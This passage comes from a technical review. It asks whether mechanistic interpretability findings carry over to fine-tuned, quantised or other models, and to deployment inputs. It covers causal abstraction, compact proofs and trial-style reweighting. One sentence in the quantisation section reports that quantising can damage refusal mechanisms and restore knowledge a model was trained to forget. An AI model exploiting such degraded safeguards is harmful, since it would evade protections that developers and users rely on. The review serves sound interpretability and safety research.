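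These results describe the circuits' structure. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the old circuit still works inside the fine-tuned model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can perform the same computation. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits more directly on four tasks, using a fully fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B as the reference. Circuits located from the original weights matched the fine-tuned model's circuit less well than circuits from a method that tries to predict how training will change the weights. This comparison and Wang and colleagues' results are reasons to repeat an experiment after fine-tuning, particularly if the fine-tuning taught the model something it could not do before.

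The changes may still be confined to a small part of the network. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and compared its sparse autoencoder features before and after. Most of the change was in a small subset of features. Zeroing those features quickly ruined the model's performance on mathematics, while zeroing random features did little harm. If this is typical, the diagram could omit S nodes from most features. However, the comparison used the same autoencoder for both versions of the model, so it assumed that each feature had kept its meaning.

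*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on where the S nodes belong. It compares six base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a German text was by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models made poor use of this information in their answers. Post-training reduced how well the answers separated the two kinds of text by an average of 0.34 standard deviations.

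Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true. Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it, and post-training corrected their answers. So findings that a model represents a property survived post-training better than findings about how its answer depends on that property. In the diagram, an S node belongs mainly on the step from representation to answer, although post-training changed the representation too in several cases.

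The changed weights can still be in earlier layers. In the two models with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible for the change on the authorship task were in the early layers. He then swapped activations between checkpoints and found that, from the middle of the network onwards, the change was carried by activations at the positions after the text, where the question appears in the prompt. A researcher who placed S nodes according to where behaviour changed could therefore put them in the wrong layers.

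There is less evidence on quantisation. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that storing weights in 4 or 8 bits hardly changed the number of dead neurons, which never activate. It did change the number of neurons with a large influence on the output, in a direction that depended on the size of the model. Neither count shows whether ablating a particular component still has the same effect after quantisation. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes mechanistic work on quantised models as preliminary and fragmented. Some existing studies report damage to refusal mechanisms and the return of knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget. Until there is more evidence, it is safer to repeat the experiment on the quantised model, which takes little effort, than to assume that rounding the weights is harmless.

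### From one model to another

To transport a finding between separately trained models, researchers have to decide which components to compare before they can ask whether a mechanism differs. A selection diagram compares each variable with its counterpart in the other setting, and two models may not have obvious counterparts. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. If researchers retrained the same model from different random starting weights, they would have no reason to expect head 2 in layer 4 to do the same job.

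Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job, so that removing them has similar effects.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in similar ways.
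- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

He tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the Pythia language models with nine random starting points each. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

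Only functional correspondence bears directly on whether an intervention's effect will carry over. Trott acknowledges that he did not test it, since he measured where the heads attend but not the effect of removing them. He also regards function as the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same. The other kinds of correspondence are better seen as ways to find the right component in a new model, where the researcher still has to run the ablation.

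In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still use the model's algorithm. Then they check whether the activations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other model's variants. The score is 1 if the two models can't be distinguished this way. On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits for the task.

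Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one many times larger. This is reasonable for the outline of an algorithm but not for the size of an effect, because larger models spread the same algorithm over more components. The score also comes from 200 sentences of a single type, so two models that match on those sentences could still process a user's longer message differently. Researchers therefore need to state the input distribution for a shared interpretation, just as they do for a finding about one model.

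Even when models share structure, some kinds of finding transfer better than others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes an experiment that mapped directions in activation space between three model families, going both ways for each pair. Probe directions transferred more reliably than steering directions, and the best mapping method differed between the two. Laubrock similarly found that post-training changed what a model represents less than it changed how the representation affects the answer.

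### The state of the tools

Hardly any software exists for this kind of analysis on a network. Mechanistic Validity, the set of proposed standards mentioned earlier, has a page on it, *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)*. The page describes a script that would build a selection diagram, derive a transport formula and check the result, but so far the script is only a stub.

The page also describes a test that compares the circuits found in two models. It scores them as

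1 − SHD / (|C₁| + |C₂|),

where SHD is the number of connections found in one circuit but not the other, and |C₁| and |C₂| are the circuits' sizes. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 of them score 1 − 80/200 = 0.6. A score above 0.8 counts as evidence that the circuit transports, and one below 0.4 means that it is specific to one model.

Rai's data give a reason to doubt these thresholds. For circuits from variants of the same task, overlap was measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. The median was 0.54 for pairs that worked on each other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Under the formula above, these scores are about 0.70, 0.71 and 0.62, all between the two thresholds. These comparisons were within models, not between them, but they suggest that counting shared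 connections is a poor way to tell which findings will carry over.

The page's rule for transport is also stricter than the theory. It treats a circuit as transportable if its structure doesn't depend on variables that an S node affects. In a network with fixed weights, S points to the input and every component depends on the input, so no circuit would qualify, even though a circuit has the same effect on any given input in both settings. Felekis and colleagues offer a more promising starting point. They assume two models with the same variables and the same graph that differ in a known set of mechanisms, much like a network before and after fine-tuning a few of its layers. They look for a single map that carries the effects of all interventions from one model to the other. They have tested this on simulated data and one ecological dataset, but not on a neural network.

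## Ruling out rival accounts that fit the test inputs equally well

In the translation example, "doctor" and "male" always occurred together, so no experiment on those data could show which one the neuron responded to. A network small enough to check by hand shows how a false account can pass every intervention test for the same reason. It has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

X₃ = X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₃,

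where X₅ is the output. Nothing uses X₄, so X₁ alone determines the output. In the test distribution the two inputs are always equal, which leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose a researcher proposes a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before it, and matches Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅. On this account X₂ drives the output, but in the network it does not. The usual formal test is causal abstraction, which requires that setting a variable in the account gives the same result as setting the matching part of the network and translating the outcome into the account's variables. The only intermediate variable is Y₂, so the test has six cases, shown in the first six rows of the table.

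| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network (X₁ to X₅) | Translated (X₂, X₃, X₅) | Account (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X₃ = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X₃ = 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X₃ = 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
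| (1, 1) | X₃ = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The account matches the network in all six cases but fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The correct account, with Y₁ matched to X₁, passes the same six cases and also gets (1, 0) right.

An explanation limited to typical inputs can be worth having, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on those inputs and break on contrived ones. But restricting the false account to inputs where X₁ = X₂ corrects only its predictions. Its explanation is still wrong, because X₂ does nothing even when the two inputs are equal. The condition does help in judging whether the predictions will carry over to deployment, since anyone with a log of deployment inputs can check whether it holds. However, a researcher who knew to write down "X₁ = X₂" would already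 have noticed the correlation. In a language model, thousands of features of the text occur together, so the condition that matters may well be one that nobody wrote down.

The researcher could have caught this mistake without new inputs by changing X₄, the only route from X₂ to the output, and seeing that the output stayed the same. Causal abstraction, as defined above, doesn't require this check, because the account leaves X₄ out. The check works only because the two inputs take separate routes. If a single unit combined them, say as X₃ = X₁ AND X₂, then the accounts "X₁ drives the output", "X₂ drives the output" and "both are needed" would make the same predictions on every test input under every intervention on X₃ or anything after it.

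### How many accounts fit one network

In the toy example, each variable in the account matches one variable in the network. Researchers usually allow more complex maps, since a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, causal abstraction rules out almost no accounts. The proof allows any reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of variables, some of which stand for the variables of an algorithm. To test the fit, an experimenter replaces the value of one of these variables with its value on a second input, converts the list back into activations, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

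Their theorem states that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
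- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations identify the input exactly, the map can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it supplies an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the test reveals little about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, on the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm they looked for checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. In the Pythia language models, the maps reached near-perfect accuracy even when the weights were random. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

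A map may exist and still be hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and its accuracy was low on another set. The map did well on new prompts that used the training names, so a held-out sample from the same distribution would not have revealed the problem.

Limiting the accounts to something very simple does not make them unique either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They assumed that each part of an explanation is a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and then enumerated the possibilities:

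- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own.
- Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.
- Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but not to one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't leave a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including using causal tests to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. In the toy network, testing X₄ would have met that requirement.

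These counts are less worrying than they look when the question is whether findings carry over to deployment. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, and all 85 circuits give the correct output on all four. The explanations differ on how the network works but predict the same outputs. Rival explanations are a problem for a prediction about deployment when they match on the test inputs but predict different outputs on inputs that users will send, or when they predict different effects for an intervention that someone plans to make.

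### Breaking correlations in the test inputs

The simplest remedy is to vary separately the features that could be mistaken for each other. In the toy network, adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the test distribution is enough. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which no one can tell apart unless one changes while the other stays the same. They discuss a type of sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it will not separate them.

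Separating features takes fewer prompts than testing every combination of them. Suppose a researcher sets each of a template's 20 yes-or-no features by coin toss for each prompt. The probability that two given features match on all n prompts, or differ on all of them, is 2¹⁻ⁿ. There are 190 pairs, so with 20 prompts the chance that any pair stays confounded is below 0.04%. Measuring each feature's effect takes more prompts, and so does ruling out accounts that involve combinations, such as "the third feature matters only when the seventh is present".

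This remedy works only for features that the template can vary. Some features are also hard to separate in natural text. A researcher can easily write about a female doctor, but a long legal contract written like a text message may be so odd that researchers would learn little about either from the network's response.

### Adding inputs on which the rivals disagree

If researchers have written down two explicit accounts, they can work out what each predicts and look for inputs where the predictions differ, all without using the network. Running the network once on such an input can eliminate at least one account, as (1, 0) does in the toy example. A later section describes an experiment on parentheses classifiers that tests accounts against new inputs.

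Software can also compare an account with a circuit directly. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver, a program that decides whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, on tasks that included closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The solver looks for an input, within a declared set, on which the circuit's choice differs from the account's. It either returns such an input or proves that there is none, in which case the account is right about the circuit's choice for every input in the set.

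The declared set of inputs matters more than the number of rival accounts for whether a finding carries over to deployment. Two accounts that disagree only on inputs that never occur in deployment make the same predictions about deployment, so there is no need to choose between them. The search for inputs that separate rivals should therefore concentrate on those plausible in deployment, even if the accounts differ more on stranger ones. This search can rule out only rivals that someone has thought of.

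### Restricting the map between account and network

Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on maps of unlimited complexity, so an obvious response is to allow only simple ones. Most researchers use linear maps, which rotate the activations but can't act as lookup tables. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Maps built from eight-layer networks were near-perfect from the start, before the model had learned anything.

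Linear maps are more informative than non-linear ones, provided that networks store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store some that way. Sutter and colleagues read the wider literature as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a researcher who allows only linear maps may reject a true account. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps themselves had learned part of the task.

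A researcher can also demand more of the map. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require it to work in both directions, from activations to the account's variables and back. They divide the network and the account into matching steps and set out four conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** after each step, the account's variables equal the network's activations, translated.
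- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for each step by itself, when it starts from the network's own translated activations.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first steps with the account's leaves the output unchanged.
- **Component replaceability:** so does replacing any single step.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over a stated input distribution, and researchers can estimate ε from a sample. Small errors can add up across steps, so testing each step separately isn't enough.

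Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained to determine whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The first layer parses the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then respond to formulas that particular assignments of true and false satisfy. The researchers tested two accounts of these neurons. In the simple account, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other account used decision trees, which can represent more complicated rules. The simple account's predictions differed from the network's final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. But its predictions of the neurons' states were wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. (All four figures are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.) Someone who tested only the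 outputs would have favoured the account that described the network's internals less accurately.

The axioms can therefore reject accounts that reach the right answer by the wrong steps, but they do not help when inputs are correlated. The false account of the toy network satisfies all four axioms with no errors, because X₂ equals X₃ on every test input. Its map is also as simple as possible. Restricting the map prevents it from doing the network's computation, but the test inputs must still include cases where X₁ and X₂ differ.

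### Arguing from the weights over the whole input space

You can see from the toy network's equations that X₂ is irrelevant, without running any inputs. The equivalent for a real network is to prove a statement about the weights that holds for every input in some set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for one-layer transformers with one attention head. The task was to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

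Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, which were right 99.92% of the time on average and all appeared to use the same mechanism. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. They used this account to write calculations on a model's weights that always give a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof combines a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights with the result of running the calculation on one model.

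They compared proofs that relied on the account to different degrees:

| Proof | What it uses | Proven accuracy | Computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The division of the model into separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof saves work by showing that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proof also treats many of the smaller numbers as interchangeable, because the account implies that the head mostly ignores them. Where an account leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case, so a false account makes the bound looser but not invalid. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations*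 (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

These percentages assume that all inputs are equally common. A proof's guarantee for a sequence it covers holds however often that sequence occurs, but if deployment inputs came only from the 5% of sequences that the cubic proof doesn't cover, the proof could guarantee nothing about them. A larger problem is that worst-case errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the real errors stayed small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in deeper networks.

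Other researchers have kept the proofs manageable by covering fewer inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers that provably match the full model on every image in a small region around each chosen image. Circuits found by the usual method, which checks only samples, met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits met it in every case and were only slightly larger, but finding one took three to fifty minutes instead of less than a second.

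In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had given the same label because both attend to an earlier copy of the current token. They tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. The heads already differed somewhat, since the second showed the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60 unaltered prompts. At the sizes Zhang and colleagues treat as realistic, the changes are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the range they tested around each prompt contains no other text a user could type.

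Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use larger regions that span each word's synonyms. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar stand-in for part of the model, can depart from the model within each region. The verification software cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they work on one layer at a time and build each layer's region from sampled activations. Some synonyms may therefore produce activations outside the region, where the guarantee for that layer doesn't apply.

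To prove a result at the scale of GPT-2, Somani changed the model. He removed some operations that are hard to verify, replaced attention heads with short programs, and then proved that a circuit with three connections closes quotations correctly on 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. Circuits extracted in the usual way were repeatedly almost, but not exactly, right on new prompts. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

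| Work | Model | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, one attention head | All 16.8 million possible inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | A small region around each chosen image |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny; GPT-2 with up to 355 million parameters | A tiny region around each prompt |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 and other open models, one layer at a time | A region spanning synonyms of each word |
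| Somani | A rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 Small | 1,280 listed prompts |

A proof that holds for every input in a set also holds for every distribution over that set, so it carries over without reweighting to any deployment whose inputs all belong to the set. None of these sets comes close to covering what people type into a chatbot. Proofs are more promising where a developer controls the input format and can list what the model will receive. For open-ended text, researchers still have to rely on breaking correlations and looking for inputs that distinguish between the rival accounts they can think of.

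## Calculating the effect under deployment inputs

Once researchers have a selection diagram and have ruled out the rival accounts they can think of, predicting an average effect in deployment is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a steering vector makes a language model more likely to flag doubtful answers. Researchers run each test prompt with and without the vector and find that it raises the flagging rate by 60 percentage points on short prompts and by 10 on long ones.

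| Kind of prompt | Effect of steering | Share in testing | Share in deployment | Deployment share ÷ test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 90% | 30% | 1/3 |
| Long | 0.10 | 10% | 70% | 7 |

The average effect in testing is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. The transport formula keeps the two effects and replaces the shares, so the predicted effect in deployment is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.25. A developer who relied on the test average would expect an effect more than twice as large. The calculation assumes that, once length is accounted for, no other difference between test prompts and users' prompts changes the average effect. Users' long prompts, for example, must respond to steering, on average, as the long test prompts did.

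### Weighting prompts and modelling effects

Researchers can get the same answer by weighting individual prompts. Each test prompt's weight is its kind's share of deployment prompts divided by that kind's share of test prompts, as shown in the last column of the table. With 1,000 test prompts, the weighted average is (900 × 1/3 × 0.60 + 100 × 7 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.25.

When prompts differ in many features, there are too many kinds to count one by one, so researchers estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from logged deployment prompts. If the classifier gives a prompt probability p of coming from the test, the prompt's weight is (1 − p) / p. For example, if the training data has 1,000 prompts from each source and 900 of the 1,200 short prompts come from the test, p is 0.75 for short prompts and their weight is 1/3. The other 100 test prompts are among the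 800 long prompts, so p is 0.125 for long prompts and their weight is 7.

Trials need one more factor because each patient gets only one of the treatments. *Data integration in causal inference*, a review of methods for combining studies, gives an estimator for the average outcome in the target population under treatment a. In simplified notation, it is

(1/N\*) Σᵢ [(1 − p(xᵢ)) / p(xᵢ)] × yᵢ / e(xᵢ).

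The sum covers the trial participants who received treatment a, and N\* is the number of people in the target data. The outcome for participant i is yᵢ, and e(xᵢ) is the probability that the trial would assign treatment a to someone with characteristics xᵢ. If a coin toss decided the treatment, e is 1/2, so each participant also represents someone who got the other treatment. Researchers who run every prompt under both treatments can drop e and replace yᵢ with the measured difference.

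It is easy to check whether weighting has made the test inputs match the deployment inputs on the features used to calculate the weights. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention*, which generalises a trial in Zambia and South Africa, compares the participants' characteristics with those of the target population before and after weighting. A good match doesn't show that these were the right characteristics to use.

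The alternative to weighting is an outcome model, which describes how the effect depends on the features. In the example, the effect is 0.10 + 0.50s, where s is 1 for a short prompt and 0 for a long one. The average of s in deployment is 0.3, so the average effect is again 0.25. When the effect is linear in the features, the only deployment data researchers need are the features' averages. This could suit an outside auditor if the company will disclose the share of long prompts but not its users' conversations.

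An outcome model can also give precise but unfounded estimates for inputs outside the tested range. Suppose the researchers find an effect of 0.60 for 100-token prompts and 0.10 for 500-token prompts. A straight line through these points predicts an effect of −0.53 at 1,000 tokens, meaning that steering would make flagging much rarer, although no one has tested a prompt that long. Weighting can't produce such an estimate, because there are no 1,000-token test prompts to weight.

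Researchers can also combine the methods by weighting the test data and then fitting the outcome model to the weighted data. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) compared this combination with the outcome model alone in simulations. The combination avoided the bias that the outcome model alone produced when it was wrong about a feature recorded in both populations. However, the combined estimates varied more from sample to sample, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 93% to 94% of the time, even when the outcome model was right.

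### The cost of extreme weights

In the invented example, 100 long prompts supply 70% of the total weight, so the answer depends heavily on a small part of the data. The resulting loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each prompt's weight. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 200, so the 1,000 weighted prompts are about as informative as 200 drawn from deployment. If 99% of the test prompts had been short, the effective sample size would have been about 20.

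Medical researchers often limit the largest weights. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, which transports findings from two trials of treatments for opioid addiction, trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* truncates estimated probabilities of trial participation below 1%, which also limits the weights.

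Capping the weights makes an estimate more precise but moves it back towards the test average. In the example, capping the weights at 3 raises the effective sample size from 200 to 360, but it also moves the estimate from 0.25 to 0.35. With a neural network, it's usually better to write more long prompts, an option a trial team doesn't have once it has finished recruiting. A test with 300 short prompts and 700 long ones matches the deployment mix without any weights, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000.

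A classifier that reads the full text could probably tell template prompts from users' messages almost perfectly. It would give nearly every test prompt a p close to 1 and a weight close to 0, so the estimate would depend mostly on the few exceptions. Using only the features that modify the effect avoids this. For example, if users make more typos than researchers do, but typos don't change the effect of steering, weighting by typos increases the variance of the estimate without reducing its bias.

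Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers who are unsure whether a feature modifies the effect assume it does, since trials are usually too small to settle the question. This is sensible for trials, but researchers studying a network can test whether typos modify the effect by adding them to the same prompts and repeating the steering.

### Reweighting an HIV trial

In 2010, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart applied weighting to ACTG 320, a trial that randomly assigned adults with HIV to one of two drug combinations. The newer combination, which included a protease inhibitor, reduced the rate of AIDS and death. Cole and Stuart wanted to estimate the effect among everyone diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. In *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, they used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a person with given characteristics would be in the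 trial, then weighted the participants by the inverse of that probability.

Nguyen and colleagues, including Cole and Stuart, used the same trial and target population but studied a different outcome, CD4 cell count, which indicates the state of a patient's immune system. The trial's data are not public, so they used a synthetic dataset that imitates them. Their results therefore illustrate the method but are not evidence about the drugs.

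The 933 people in the synthetic trial included smaller shares of people under 30 (11% versus 34%), women (16% versus 27%) and non-white people (47% versus 64%) than the 54,220 people in the target population. After weighting, both arms of the trial matched the target population to within about one percentage point on all three characteristics.

The estimated effect changed much less than the mix of people. After a small correction for differences between the trial's two arms, the newer treatment raised the CD4 count by 33.9 (95% confidence interval 25.4 to 42.3). Weighting to the target population changed the estimate to 37.4 (27.0 to 47.8). The interval became about 23% wider, roughly as if a third of the participants had dropped out. The effect can therefore be similar in two very different populations if they differ mostly in characteristics that hardly modify it.

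### Effect modifiers that nobody recorded in deployment

The prediction of 0.25 for the steering vector fails if length is only a proxy for something else. Suppose that 80% of the long test prompts are documents, on which steering has an effect of 0.125, and 20% are code, on which it has none. The average effect on long prompts in the test is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, as before. In deployment, 20% of the long prompts are documents and 80% are code, so the average effect on them is 0.025. The true effect in deployment is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.025, or about 0.20.

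If the deployment logs show what each long prompt contains, the researchers can add this to the features and get the right answer. If the logs record only length, they can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating the answer for every plausible value of the missing quantity. Let q be the share of code among long prompts in deployment. The average effect is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.125 × (1 − q) = 0.2675 − 0.0875q.

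The effect is between 0.18 and 0.27 for any q from 0 to 1, so a developer who needs an effect of at least 0.15 doesn't have to find out how much code users send.

Nguyen and colleagues use a more general version of this formula. Let Z be the effect modifiers recorded in both populations and V those recorded only in the trial. In a linear model, the average effect in the target population is

βₐ + β_z E\*[Z] + β_v E\*[V],

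where E\* is an average over the target population. The coefficients come from the trial, and researchers vary E\*[V] over a plausible range. In the HIV example, V was severe immune suppression, defined as a CD4 count of 50 or lower at the start. It affected 46% of the trial's participants, but the target data didn't include it.

In the unweighted trial data, the treatment raised the CD4 count by about 20 among white participants without severe immune suppression and by 41 to 45 in the other three combinations of race and immune status. Nguyen and colleagues varied the unknown share of people with severe immune suppression from 20% to 60%. As the share increased, the estimated average effect rose from 36.2 to 39.3 with the outcome model alone, but fell slightly, from 38.4 to 37.5, when they weighted the data first. Because the estimates moved in opposite directions, neither analysis is strong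 evidence of how immune suppression changes the average effect. In both, though, the share has little effect on the prediction, especially compared with the confidence limits, which run from 26 to 51.

This analysis works only if the trial recorded V, because β_v comes from the trial's data. Nguyen and colleagues show that the analysis can't be extended to a modifier missing from both datasets, correcting an error in earlier work. If a trial of an addiction treatment never measured how severe each patient's addiction was, researchers can't recover that information later. But researchers who study a network have the text of every test prompt, so they can label the code once someone suspects it matters.

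They can't do this for a modifier nobody has thought of, but they can work out how wrong the prediction would have to be to change a decision. Suppose again that the developer needs an average effect of 0.15. If the effect on short prompts stays at 0.60, the effect on long prompts would have to fall from 0.10 to about −0.04 before the average dropped below 0.15, which means steering would have to make flagging rarer on long prompts. Deciding whether that is plausible takes judgement, but it's a much narrower question than whether the finding "generalises".

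### Kinds of input missing from the test

Weighting and sensitivity analysis both require test and deployment inputs to overlap in combinations of features as well as in each feature separately. A test with long English prompts and short French ones provides no evidence about long French prompts, even though it includes both long prompts and French prompts.

Suppose that a fifth of deployment prompts come from a customer's application, in a format the researchers have never seen, and that the rest are 30% short and 70% long. Suppose also, for simplicity, that length screens off everything else among the familiar prompts. Their average effect is then 0.25, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to the overall average. A rate can't change by more than 1 in either direction, so the unfamiliar fifth can add anything from −0.20 to 0.20. The average effect in deployment is therefore between 0.00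 and 0.40.

These bounds assume nothing about the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers can narrow them by adding information or assumptions:

| What the researchers know or assume about the unfamiliar prompts | Bounds on the average effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| The model flags 15% of its answers to them without steering | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| The same, and steering never makes flagging rarer | 0.20 to 0.37 |
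| The effect on them lies between 0.10 and 0.60, as on the familiar prompts | 0.22 to 0.32 |

The 15% in the second row could come from deployment logs, without any experiment. If the model flags 15% of its answers, steering can't lower the rate by more than 0.15 or raise it by more than 0.85. The last row gives the narrowest bounds but depends on the strongest assumption, that an unknown format behaves like the known ones.

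The width of the bounds is proportional to the share of untested prompts. If that share were 1% instead of 20%, the bounds would be 0.02 wide even with no information about the untested prompts. A small gap in overlap therefore has little effect on a claim about an average, though it can undermine a claim about every input.

Overlap often fails in medicine because trials exclude certain patients. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites findings that between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one long-running study would have been ineligible for HIV trials. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no members in the trial. In the ACTG 320 example, the participants were aged 16 to 75, while the target population was aged 13 to 80. Nguyen and colleagues could not restrict the prediction to people aged 16 to 75 because the target data gave only age groups, so they assumed that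 age does not modify the effect.

Restricting the claim is often the best choice for a network too. The researchers in the invented example can report an average effect of 0.25 on familiar prompts and say they have no estimate for the customer's application. If they can get a description of the application's prompt format, they can write prompts in that format and measure the effect.

### One map from the source to the target

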